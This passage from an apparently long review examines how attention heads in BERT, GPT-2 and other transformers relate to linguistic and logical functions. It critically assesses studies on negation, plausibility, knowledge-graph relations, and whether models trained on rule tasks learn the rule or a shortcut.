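These comparisons don't test a stated expectation, but Zhao and Bethard (2020) supplied one in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*. They argue that if a pattern of attention explains how a model handles some piece of linguistic knowledge, training on a task that needs this knowledge should strengthen the pattern. If the model learns the task and the pattern doesn't get stronger, the model must be using some other mechanism.

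Their test case was negation. In "I had given him no sign of my occupation", the cue is "no", and its scope is the part of the sentence that it negates. They hypothesised that, in some heads, words inside the scope give their largest attention weight to the cue and words outside it do not. Each head can then be scored as a classifier. Precision is the share of words linked to the cue that are in scope, recall is the share of in-scope words linked to the cue, and the F1 score combines the two. Unlike the accuracy that Clark and colleagues used, precision penalises a head for linking the wrong words.

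In pretrained BERT-base, the best head had a precision of 76.2%, a recall of 41.5% and an F1 of 53.8. The best fixed position had an F1 of 20.4. Labeling every word as in scope gave an F1 of 50.7, almost as high as the head's, but a precision of only 34%. In Zhao and Bethard's regression on the head's attention, whether a word was in scope explained far more of the variation than its distance from the cue.

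Ten copies of each model were fine-tuned on each of two tasks, both using the same Sherlock Holmes stories. In the negation task, the model had to mark which tokens were in the scope of a negation. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary was assigned an arbitrary fixed label, which the model could only memorise. Any change that also appears after the control task is an effect of fine-tuning in general, not of learning negation. The table gives the F1 for negation scope, averaged over all heads.

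| Model | Pretrained | After control task | After negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

All four models improved after the negation task, but only the two base models improved significantly more than after the control task. BERT-large improved from 5.9 to 8.0 after the negation task but to 8.3 after the control task, so its improvement doesn't support the hypothesis. It was still slightly better than BERT-base at the negation task itself, with an F1 of 95.1 against 92.8, so it probably represents negation in some other way.

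Zhao and Bethard also checked whether the same heads matched negation in a second data set, which contains product and film reviews labelled under different conventions. The rank correlation between the heads' F1 scores on the two data sets was 0.415 in pretrained BERT-base. It rose to 0.516 after fine-tuning on the negation task but barely changed, to 0.409, after fine-tuning on the control task. This makes it less likely that the heads had adapted only to one genre or one set of labelling rules.

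In BERT-base, the best head's score for matching negation rose from 53.8 to 67.7 after fine-tuning. In general, though, the heads that matched negation best before fine-tuning did not gain the most, and the gains were spread over many heads in layers 6 to 10. Zhao and Bethard suggest that this spread explains why Kovaleva and colleagues could disable heads with so little harm to performance. Zhao and Bethard didn't disable any heads themselves, so their evidence that the base models use this attention pattern is indirect.

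### Plausible nouns in GPT-2

Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, measured both the match and the causal effect in the same model, the smallest pretrained GPT-2. The sentences came from an experiment on human reading. A butler shatters a plate in one version and a letter in another. Each sentence also contains a distractor, such as "cup" or "tie", that is not the thing being shattered.

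Ryu scored each head by how often the verb attended more to the plausible noun than to the implausible one. A head counted as a plausibility head if it scored above 70% for both the verb's real object and the distractor. Ryu reports 18 such heads out of 144, although the published list has 19. The best two reached 95%.

Ryu measured the effect on behaviour using surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a word a lower probability. In the intact model, an implausible object raised the surprisal of the verb by 4.81 bits. Setting the attention of all the plausibility heads to zero reduced this difference to 0.77 bits, which was no longer statistically significant. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads instead reduced it to 2.40 bits, averaged over 100 random sets.

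Most of the drop came from a single head in the first layer, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the matching heads as a group produce the difference. Removing that head alone reduced the difference to 1.29 bits, a drop about seven-eighths as large as the one from removing the whole set. Its match with plausibility did not stand out within the group. The head was also important for prediction in general. Removing it raised the average surprisal per token in a story by Hans Christian Andersen from 5.47 to 7.27 bits, whereas for 95% of the heads, removing one changed the average by less than 0.1 bits.

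The random sets were therefore a weaker control than they seem, because only about one in eight would have contained this head. A fairer comparison would remove all the plausibility heads except this one. Ryu's distractor results are some evidence that the other heads matter too, since the effect of an implausible distractor shrank gradually as Ryu removed heads one by one. Still, ranking the heads by their match would not have identified the one with the largest effect.

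### The dispute over attention as explanation

Meanwhile, other researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with a single attention layer on top.

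Neither condition held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task with newsgroup posts. Gradients track how the output responds to small changes in each word. Shuffling the attention weights often made little difference to the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction.

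Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer caused the problem, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector before attention is applied. In a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation on film reviews was about 0.65. Transformers also mix information between positions, in every layer, so they may have the same problem, though Jain and Wallace didn't test any.

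Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to Jain and Wallace's experiments with alternative weights. Those experiments chose new weights separately for each text, without using the trained component that normally computes them. This leaves so much freedom that finding an alternative is unsurprising. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be good.

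Their own experiments had mixed results. On two news tasks, making all the attention weights equal lowered F1 by less than one point. The models barely needed attention for these tasks, so the tasks can't settle whether attention explains predictions. On other tasks, they trained entire networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights. This worked, although the new weights usually differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contain information about which words matter.

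Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's decision depends on the kind of explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, and a faithful one describes how the model reached its decision. Attention can still offer a plausible explanation, but the existence of alternatives is a reason not to treat it as the only faithful one.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that the debate over attention weights was about the wrong tool. It recommends that anyone studying which input words mattered use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients or deleting words, because these take the whole computation into account, while attention weights describe only one step. The paper also points out that most of the evidence came from text classification, where attention matters little, whereas giving every word equal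 weight seriously harms machine translation.

They still consider the role of individual heads a legitimate subject, and Clark and colleagues defended their own work on similar grounds. Clark and colleagues wanted to find out what BERT had learned, and a head that tracks direct objects is a finding even if the model doesn't always use it. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it can't also claim that the head explains what the model does.

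More recent assessments mostly accept this division of labour. Kadem and Zheng treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses that interventions must test. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that attention scores can aid understanding but do not necessarily identify explanations.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the question directly in pretrained left-to-right language models. They studied function tokens, meaning function words and punctuation such as "of", "the" and commas. These tokens affect predictions in some models. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions before a word usually harmed its prediction more than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya then added a constant to the query-key scores of all function tokens, in every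 head and layer, which raised the attention on them by 16 to 24%.

The extra attention had no effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, seemed to harm the 3-billion-parameter one, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. However, they confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, while the behaviour they measured involved much longer distances. They also changed every head at once, so they could easily have missed a single head whose attention does matter.

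## Heads shared by several knowledge-graph relations

The BERT studies mostly scored heads by where they attend. Later studies of knowledge-graph relations, such as (hammer, used for, driving nails), also measured what a head adds to the model's output. They found many heads that match more than one relation, but establishing what such a head does is harder.

### The relation index

An induction head, in the original sense, continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "a nice" and later "a" again, the head attends to "nice" and raises its score as the next word. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that do more than copy, which they call semantic induction heads. When such a head attends to the first member of a knowledge-graph triple, it raises the score of the last member.

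Ren and colleagues tested InternLM2-1.8B, a pretrained model with 384 heads, on 1,000 scientific abstracts that come with knowledge graphs. The graphs contain seven relations: part-of, compare, used-for, feature-of, hyponym-of ("a kind of"), evaluate-for and conjunction. Most names in the abstracts have several tokens, so the researchers replaced each name with a single capital letter. They also removed the most frequent function words to reduce noise, although words such as "of" and "for" often help to express these relations.

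Take the triple (B, used for, D). The relation index of a head for this triple comes from four steps:

1. Choose a position in the text after both B and D. It counts only if the head attends to B more than to any other token, with at least about 2.2 times the weight of the runner-up.
2. Convert the head's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep only the tokens that have already occurred in the text. Subtract their mean probability from each, and set negative results to zero.
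4. Divide the result for D by the sum of the results for all these tokens.

With $p_k$ for the probability of an earlier token and $\bar p$ for the mean, the index is

$$a = \frac{\max(0,\; p_D - \bar p)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; p_k - \bar p)}$$

Suppose that five different tokens have occurred, and that the head gives D 6%, B 4% and the other three nothing. The mean is 2%, which leaves 4 points for D and 2 for B, so the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. Ren and colleagues average this over all positions and triples. (Their printed formula computes the output from the vector at the current position, although their description is about the token that the head attends to. If they computed it that way, the index says less about what the head reads from B.)

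Each of the seven relations had a high index in 5 to 15 heads. The team also found the head with the highest index for each triple and counted how often each head ranked first. Some heads often ranked first for several relations. Ren and colleagues conclude that the mapping between heads and relations is many-to-many, and suggest that these human categories may not be mutually exclusive for the model. Some heads also had a high index in the reverse direction, from D to B.

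The index needs a stricter baseline than the one in the paper. For grammatical relations, the paper replaced the last member of every triple with the tenth token of the text, which gave values below 0.1, compared with almost 0.3 for subjects and objects. It reports no baseline for the knowledge-graph relations, which use capital letters. In a text with five letters, a head that attends to B and raises the scores of all capital letters equally would give D a fifth of the total. Its index would be 0.2 for all seven relations, though it detects none of them. Replacing D with an unrelated letter from the same text would reveal this.

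Ren and colleagues didn't disable any heads, so their results on InternLM2 are correlational. They also trained a 20-layer model from scratch and saw the index of some heads begin to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, about when the model began to pick up patterns from examples in its prompt. They infer that the heads are crucial to this ability. But a lot changes in a model early in training, so the timing alone can't show which change was responsible.

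### Scoring a head from its weights

The relation index depends on which texts the researcher runs. MAPS, a method that Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, needs no texts because it works from the head's weights alone. It computes

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U$$

where *E* holds the vector for each token as it enters the model, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and *U* converts vectors into scores for the vocabulary. The table *M* has an entry for every pair of tokens. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head would raise the score of "Paris" if it attended only to "France". (For most models, Elhelo and Geva first pass *E* through the first feed-forward network.)

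A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs for which the right answer is among the head's top *k* tokens. For most relations *k* is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary often has more tokens for the same word. The best head for capitals in Pythia 12B scored 0.97, with the right capital in its top 10 for 31 of 32 countries.

Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real weights almost never reach this threshold, even though it seems low. None did in five of the six pretrained models. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, 5 did, compared with 250 real heads.

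To check the scores against behaviour, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's output at the last word promoted "London". They did this once with the head attending only to the last word and once with its attention unrestricted. Each cell in the table gives two correlations, across all heads in a model, between the score from the weights and the head's actual output, the first for restricted attention and the second for unrestricted attention.

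| Relation | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia 12B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.88 |
| Country to language | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.84 |
| Copying a name | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.97 / 0.70 |
| Word to its last letter | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.61 / 0.20 |

The two conditions differ only in where the head attends, so a drop means that heads often attend to something other than the last word. For example, one head in GPT-2 small has a weight-based score of 0.88 for copying names. It promoted the right name only 23% of the time on the "document about" prompt, but 92% of the time on a prompt that listed repeated names. MAPS doesn't use queries and keys, so it can't show whether a head will attend to a given token.

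The high correlations also warrant some caution, because a handful of high-scoring heads can produce most of the correlation when nearly all the others score close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 5 of the 1,024 heads reach the threshold for capitals.

Ablation gives stronger evidence. Setting the 75 heads with the highest scores for capitals to zero reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. But in Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on pronouns stayed at 98% after the removal of 154 heads, so that model must have other ways to get the answer.

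Removing the target relation's heads mostly reduced accuracy much less on control tasks than on the target task, so the damage was fairly specific. However, Elhelo and Geva chose control relations that shared fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads. This excludes the relations that overlap most, so the controls can't show how removing shared heads affects the other relations that use them.

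MAPS finds plenty of sharing. In GPT-2 XL, I count 435 matches between heads and relations, spread over at most 250 heads.

Each matching head matches at least 1.7 relations on average. Many match relations from different categories, such as facts about countries and verb forms. The share of matching heads that do so falls from 38% in GPT-2 XL to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. Kadem and Zheng suggest the opposite trend, that heads in larger models each have more functions. Both could be right, because a list of 20 relations would miss most of what a large model's heads might do.

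### Mover, relation and mixture heads

A head can match a relation without containing any of its facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) showed this with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They mainly studied the pretrained model Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts covering ten relations.

A head's output is a sum over the tokens it reads, so its direct effect on the score of "Italy" has one part from the subject, "The Colosseum", and another from the relation words, "is in the country of". Chughtai and colleagues averaged each part over all prompts for a relation. They call a head a subject head if the subject part is more than ten times as large as the relation part, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

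Subject heads raise the logits of facts about the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, one of them raises "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads raise many countries at once, whatever the subject. Patching the top few relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that they carry little information about the subject. When the answer is Italy, "Italy" gets the highest logit because both kinds of head raise it. In a table of heads and relations, a relation head would therefore correlate well with "is in the country of", although its output doesn't indicate whether the answer is Italy or Spain.

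Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, followed these types of head through training. They call a subject head a "mover head" and a mixed head a "mixture head". They continued pretraining GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on short biographies of 50,000 people, most of them invented. At successive checkpoints, they identified the parts of the model that contributed most to answers about a person's city, field of study and employer.

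Mover heads were almost absent from these parts at first and then became more common, while relation heads became less common. Both trends levelled off after about seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small and four in GPT-2 Medium. The share of mixture heads stayed roughly stable. Most of the change was in the middle and later layers. Ou and colleagues interpret this change as the model learning to extract facts about a subject.

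A simpler explanation accounts for part of this. Before training, the model has no information about an invented person, so no head can get the right city from the name. Once earlier layers supply the city, a head that reads the name may count as a mover head even if its own weights have barely changed. The label therefore depends on information in the rest of the model as well as on the head, so a match found before training may not hold afterwards.

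### Three readings of a shared head

Suppose a head matches both "capital of" and "largest city of". The relations may overlap in meaning, since Paris is the right answer to both for France. The head may do something more general, such as making any city in the country a more likely output. Or it may perform two separate functions.

We can distinguish these readings using countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, where the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney. The table shows which words the head should promote when given "Australia".

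| Reading | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: the head tracks only capitals | yes | no | no | no |
| General: any city in the country | yes | yes | yes | no |
| General: anything linked to the country | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Side by side: capitals and largest cities | yes | yes | no | no |

An adequate test would need many countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Brazil, Canada and Turkey. Ordinary data sets are not a substitute if the capital is also the largest city in most of their countries.

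The seven relations that Ren and colleagues studied could be tested in a similar way. The letters have no meaning of their own, so a researcher could write versions of a text in which B is used for D, is part of D or is compared with D, and add an unrelated letter F to each. If D's index is the same in every version, the head doesn't distinguish these relations. If F's index is as high as D's, the head doesn't even track which letters are related.

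Some heads seem to have a general function. Chughtai and colleagues describe one subject head that extracts a country along with its currency and cities. Elhelo and Geva found a head in Pythia 6.9B that links "retinal" to "eye", "periodontal" to "dental" and "echocardiography" to "cardiac". This head would match separate knowledge-graph relations for diseases, body parts and medical procedures.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from whole models. They studied linear decoders, which approximate a model's step from a subject to an answer with one matrix and a constant shift. They fitted a decoder for each relation and then applied it to the subjects of every other relation. In GPT-J, the decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait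 were interchangeable, with an accuracy of around 0.65 in every combination. They conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

They also found overlap unrelated to meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "largest" and "large" often begin with the same token. A head could match two relations for a similarly superficial reason.

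In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on neutral prompts such as "France is known for" and measured how highly it ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, this measure correlated at 0.74 with how well each relation's own decoder worked. A head that raises the scores of whatever a country is known for might therefore match several relations. But these decoders, like those of Christ and colleagues, approximate many layers at once, so neither study shows that any single head works this way. Applying a head to the subjects of a relation it wasn't selected for would test this directly.

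It is more plausible that a shared head handles each relation separately when the relations have little in common. In GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva found that many heads known for copying names also promote the next year or a country's capital. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that such sharing is to be expected because transformers have to store many relations in overlapping parts of their vectors. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) provides a controlled example from models trained on several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task gets its own pair of heads. With three heads for two tasks, one head contributes negatively to the first task and positively to the second.

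Unrelated answers can come from one general function. Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head in layer 13 that matters for prompts about both sports and countries. It might have two functions, or it might promote answers in whatever category the prompt asks for. If it has the general function, it should also respond to prompts about sports leagues and nutrients, which are among the ten relations they studied.

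Held-out relations are a better test than ablation of whether the head has one general function or a separate function for each relation, provided that the prompts lead the head to attend to the relevant words. Ablating the whole head would impair predictions of both sports and countries in either case. Deleting only the part of its output that makes sports more likely wouldn't distinguish the two cases either. Sports and countries are different words, so even a head with one general function could lose its effect on sports and keep its effect on countries.

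## Models trained on rule tasks: the rule or a shortcut

When researchers measure how well an attention head matches a rule, they take the labels from the rule that generated the data. The trained model may instead have learned a shortcut that gives the same answers on that data. A head can then match the rule even though no part of the model applies it. To check for this, researchers test models on inputs where the rule and a likely shortcut give different answers. In very small models, they can also try to trace the computation.

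### Why success is not enough

Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, set out the argument that studies of rule learning tend to rely on:

1. A rule describes the task.
2. The model succeeds at the task.
3. The model would fail at the task if it had not internalised the rule.

Together these premises imply that the model has internalised the rule. The conclusion depends on the third premise, which studies rarely have evidence for, because nobody knows how well a model without the rule would do.

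Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call a rule abstract if it doesn't mention particular inputs. "Map any input to itself" is abstract, while "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" is a list of cases. But a model without an abstract rule may still handle new inputs if their vectors resemble those of familiar inputs. The researchers see no reliable way to exclude this from inputs and outputs alone.

A comparison with simpler methods can narrow the possibilities. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer trained to apply two operations in sequence, with some pairs of operations held out of training. The transformer got 28.2% right on the hardest of four held-out pairs, a right shift followed by XOR, while kernel ridge regression, which interpolates between known examples, got 7.2%. This kind of interpolation therefore doesn't explain the transformer's result. But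 the transformer clearly hadn't learned the exact combination either, although it scored 88–94% on pairs from its training data.

In their own tests, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, on short sequences drawn from two sets of ten letters. In the simpler test, they trained T5 on one set and tested it on the other. In the vocabulary flip, the letter set was enough to identify the class during training. For example, all palindromes used one set and all other sequences used the other. The test data reversed this pairing. Some versions mixed a few reversed examples into the training data. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each task's two classes.

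| Task | New letters | Flip, none mixed in | Flip, 1% mixed in | Flip, 10% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse a sequence | 100 / 97 | 75 / 72 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| Tell copies from reversals | 100 / 88 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 100 |
| Detect palindromes | 100 / 90 | 7 / 0 | 9 / 2 | 90 / 91 |
| Detect repeated letters | 96 / 100 | 8 / 10 | 27 / 12 | 30 / 10 |

Guessing would give 50% on the three classification tasks, so scores near zero mean that T5 was classifying the sequences by their letters. This shows which regularity T5 learns when two fit the training data equally well, but not what it is able to learn. When the letters didn't predict the answer in training, T5 learned something that generalized to new letters. With 10% mixed in, the letters still gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples, and T5 apparently relied on them in the repeated-letters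 task.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that T5 did better at copying and reversing because it writes the output one letter at a time. It can use the input and its own output as an external memory, whereas a classifier has to do everything internally in one pass. A simpler reason for some of the difference may be that the input in the copying task began with "copy" or "reverse", so T5 didn't need to work out which class the sequence belonged to.

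### BERT and symmetric relations

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly which facts it was trained on. In each data set, half of the relations followed one rule, such as symmetry, and the other half linked entities at random. The training data contained all the premises and 90% of the conclusions. BERT then had to complete the other 10% without the premises in its input.

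BERT correctly completed 98.4% of the test facts for symmetry, 87.2% for inversion and 0.01% for composition. It had learned to treat every relation as symmetric instead of learning which ones are. When Kassner and colleagues took facts with random relations and swapped the two entities, BERT completed the reversed fact in close to 100% of cases.

Kassner and colleagues acknowledge that their training data contained no evidence that a relation could be non-symmetric when the same entities appeared on both sides. They therefore added relations of this kind, with no reversed pairs, but BERT still recognised only 14.85% of the test facts with these relations as non-symmetric. When they added similar counterevidence for inversion, precision fell from 87.2% to 17%.

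A head that helps BERT swap the two entities would match the symmetry rule perfectly in a test set of symmetric facts. The test set also needs facts for which swapping gives a wrong answer in order to reveal the mistake.

Composition improved when Kassner and colleagues arranged the entities in groups of ten interchangeable members. For example, if planes are faster than cars and cars are faster than bikes, every plane is faster than every bike. Precision peaked at 76%, and they conclude that BERT can learn composition if the data has enough structure. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the training data already linked each plane directly to about nine of the ten bikes, and linked most of the other planes to the tenth. BERT could fill in the missing fact from these links without using the cars.

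### What RoBERTa gets right without reading the rule

*RULEBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) includes the rules in the input text, whereas Kassner and colleagues had BERT learn them from facts. The rules are Horn rules, each with a confidence attached. For example, the rule that two people with a child in common are married has a confidence of 0.7. A program generates some facts, a rule and a statement to judge, and a formal reasoner computes the probability that the statement is true. Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on this data.

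Separate models for 16 rules reached accuracies between 81% and 99.5%. A model fine-tuned on 20 rules scored between 75.7% and 93.7% on ten other rules. Saeed and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can reason with unseen rules.

The third premise is a problem here too, because a model could score well on this data while ignoring the rule. For each set of facts, the program writes eight statements, and only two of them are about what the rule implies. The others restate or alter a given fact, or make claims that neither the facts nor the rule support. A model that treats everything the text doesn't state as false would get at least six of the eight right, or 75%, when the rule has a positive conclusion. It can do better when the conclusion is negative, such as "not married", because it would treat that conclusion as true by default. Six of the ten unseen rules have negative conclusions,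 and the fine-tuned model's lowest score, 75.7%, was for a rule with a positive one. The model clearly beat 75% on two of the four rules with positive conclusions, so it probably does use some rules, but the scores overstate how much.

Saeed and colleagues found a similar effect when answers required several rules in sequence. A model not trained on such chains had an F1 of 0.264 on answers that needed one rule, but 0.552 on those that needed five. They explain that a chain of uncertain rules often has a low probability, which makes "false" the right answer. The model also answers "false" whenever it can't find the statement in the text.

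Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2023), in *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers*, tested whether RoBERTa uses the rule text. They fine-tuned it on the same data with and without that text, using chains of up to one, two, three, four or five rules, and tested every model on chains of each length. Accuracy was higher without the rule text in 20 of the 25 combinations of training and test lengths. The largest difference was for models trained on chains of up to five rules and tested on single rules, where removing the text raised accuracy from 64.9% to 82.1%.

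Nafar and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learns the rules from the facts and answers alone. This is possible because each rule has the same confidence throughout the data. For example, the rule that cousins are spouses always has a probability of 0.15. RoBERTa may therefore apply a version of the rule stored in its weights. In that case, studying which heads attend to the rule's text would not show how RoBERTa applies the rule.

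In a second data set, added words such as "usually" (0.90) or "seldom" (0.15) varied the probability from one example to the next. Without the rule text, RoBERTa now did no better than random guessing. With the text and ordinary training, it came within 0.01 of the right probability on at most 38% of questions. So RoBERTa can use the text of a rule when the task requires it, though not very precisely.

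### Transfer between logic data sets

If fine-tuning on logic problems teaches a model general rules of logic, it should also help the model solve other logic problems. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa-large on each of four data sets. People wrote the arguments in FOLIO, a program generated those in SimpleLogic, and LogicNLI and RuleTaker combine templates with manual editing. The researchers then froze each model and trained a new, small classifier on top of it for each data set. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

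| Model fine-tuned on | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained only) | 32.9 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| FOLIO | 55.1 | 27.3 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| LogicNLI | 36.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| RuleTaker | 40.3 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |
| Always the most common label | 35.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Some learning transferred between data sets, especially from LogicNLI to RuleTaker. But fine-tuning on the other data sets hardly helped with SimpleLogic, even though SimpleLogic uses only a small part of their logic. When Pirozelli and colleagues repeated the test at every layer, accuracy mostly rose only in the last few layers. They conclude that the models learned features of particular data sets and little or no general logic.

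I'd put less weight on this than they do.

The data sets also differ in their labels, wording and length, from an average of 64 words per argument in FOLIO to 467 in SimpleLogic. The new classifier uses only the vector at the first position, so it would miss a rule whose result is stored at another position. A cleaner test keeps the type of problem the same and changes only how the examples are sampled. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment of this kind. Transformers that were perfect on new examples from the training distribution performed at chance on examples from another distribution, although a transformer of that type can represent the correct solution.

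### Heads that find links in a chain

In *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, Pirozelli and Cozman (2025) examined the internals of models trained from scratch on a single rule of logic. The rule, modus ponens, is that if *p* is true and *p* implies *q*, then *q* is true. Each input contains a starting letter, six implications in random order and a final letter. For example, an input may start with *c*, list e→y, n→p, y→b, p→z, v→s and c→v, and end with *z*. Its label is True because the chain from *c* has two steps, c→v and v→s. In a False example, the chain breaks after one step.

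Small BERT-style models learned this task from 900,000 examples. A model with one layer needed 48 heads to exceed 99% accuracy, while nearly all models with two to six layers did so with six heads or fewer.

Pirozelli and Cozman propose that heads detect which implications are present and the feed-forward network checks whether they form a valid chain, rather than the models following the chain step by step. If every head detected only one thing, this would take 702 heads: 650 for the possible implications between 26 letters, and 26 each for the starting and final letters. Since 48 heads are enough, they infer that each head responds to several implications, often related ones. That would produce soft correlations, although they didn't measure any.

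They call this a shortcut because the feed-forward network would have to memorise which combinations are valid. By their count, an economical version needs 422,500 combinations for two-step problems and about 274 million for three-step problems. This could explain why their models failed to learn three-step problems, reaching near-perfect accuracy on the training data but not on new examples.

The evidence from inside the models is suggestive at best. In a model with three layers of four heads each, removing one head in the second layer reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 50%, which is chance. Removing any other head in the first two layers made almost no difference. Removing the last feed-forward network also reduced accuracy to about chance. These results show that the model depends on both parts, but not that the head detects implications or that the network checks combinations.

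The data also allows a different shortcut. Every True example consists of three separate chains of two implications each (c→v→s, e→y→b and n→p→z in the example above). Every False example consists of chains of one, four and one implications. A model can therefore find the answer by picking any implication and measuring the length of its chain, without using the starting letter.

In a three-layer model that Pirozelli and Cozman studied, with one head per layer, the first layer always attended to the third implication in the input, and the later layers followed its connections. The model still solved the task in examples where that implication has no connection to the starting or final letter. They couldn't explain how, and concluded that the model must have some other mechanism. It might be measuring the chain, which would work in those cases too.

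Pirozelli and Cozman also trained five models without the letter *p* and tested them on inputs that contained it. The best model reached 93%. They take the failure to solve the task fully as a sign that the models lack a general algorithm. But each letter has its own input weights, and those for *p* were never trained. Even a model with a general method for matching letters could make errors on a letter whose vector is essentially random.

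### Induction heads that follow a chain

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, reach a more positive conclusion about a similar task. Their model receives five implications and has to decide whether a sixth follows from them. For example, A→F follows from C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E. The model has to write out the chain first (A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F) and then a 1 for yes or a 0 for no.

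A transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks learned this from 3,072 examples and was almost perfect on 1,024 new ones. Only about a fifth of training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, and the analysis covers successful runs.

The main component is an induction head. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. This takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about A to the position of B. When A reappears, the induction head in the second layer uses A as its query, finds the matching key at the position of B, and copies B. This works even if A and B never appeared together in training, because the head only matches one A with another.

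In Maltoni and Ferrara's model, the process has three parts:

1. To complete an implication that begins with A, the second-layer head looks for an A on the left side of one of the given implications and copies the letter on its right.
2. To continue the chain after A→B, the head looks for an implication with B on its left side and copies B as the start of the next step.
3. At the end, the head checks whether the last letter of the question appears on the right side of an implication in the written chain.

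Across 4,096 new examples, the expected letter received 99.2% of the head's attention when the model completed an implication and 99.8% when it continued the chain. Maltoni and Ferrara didn't disable or patch anything, so this evidence is correlational. It is still much stronger than a similar match in a large model would be, because with only two heads and no feed-forward networks, the right letter could reach the output by hardly any other route.

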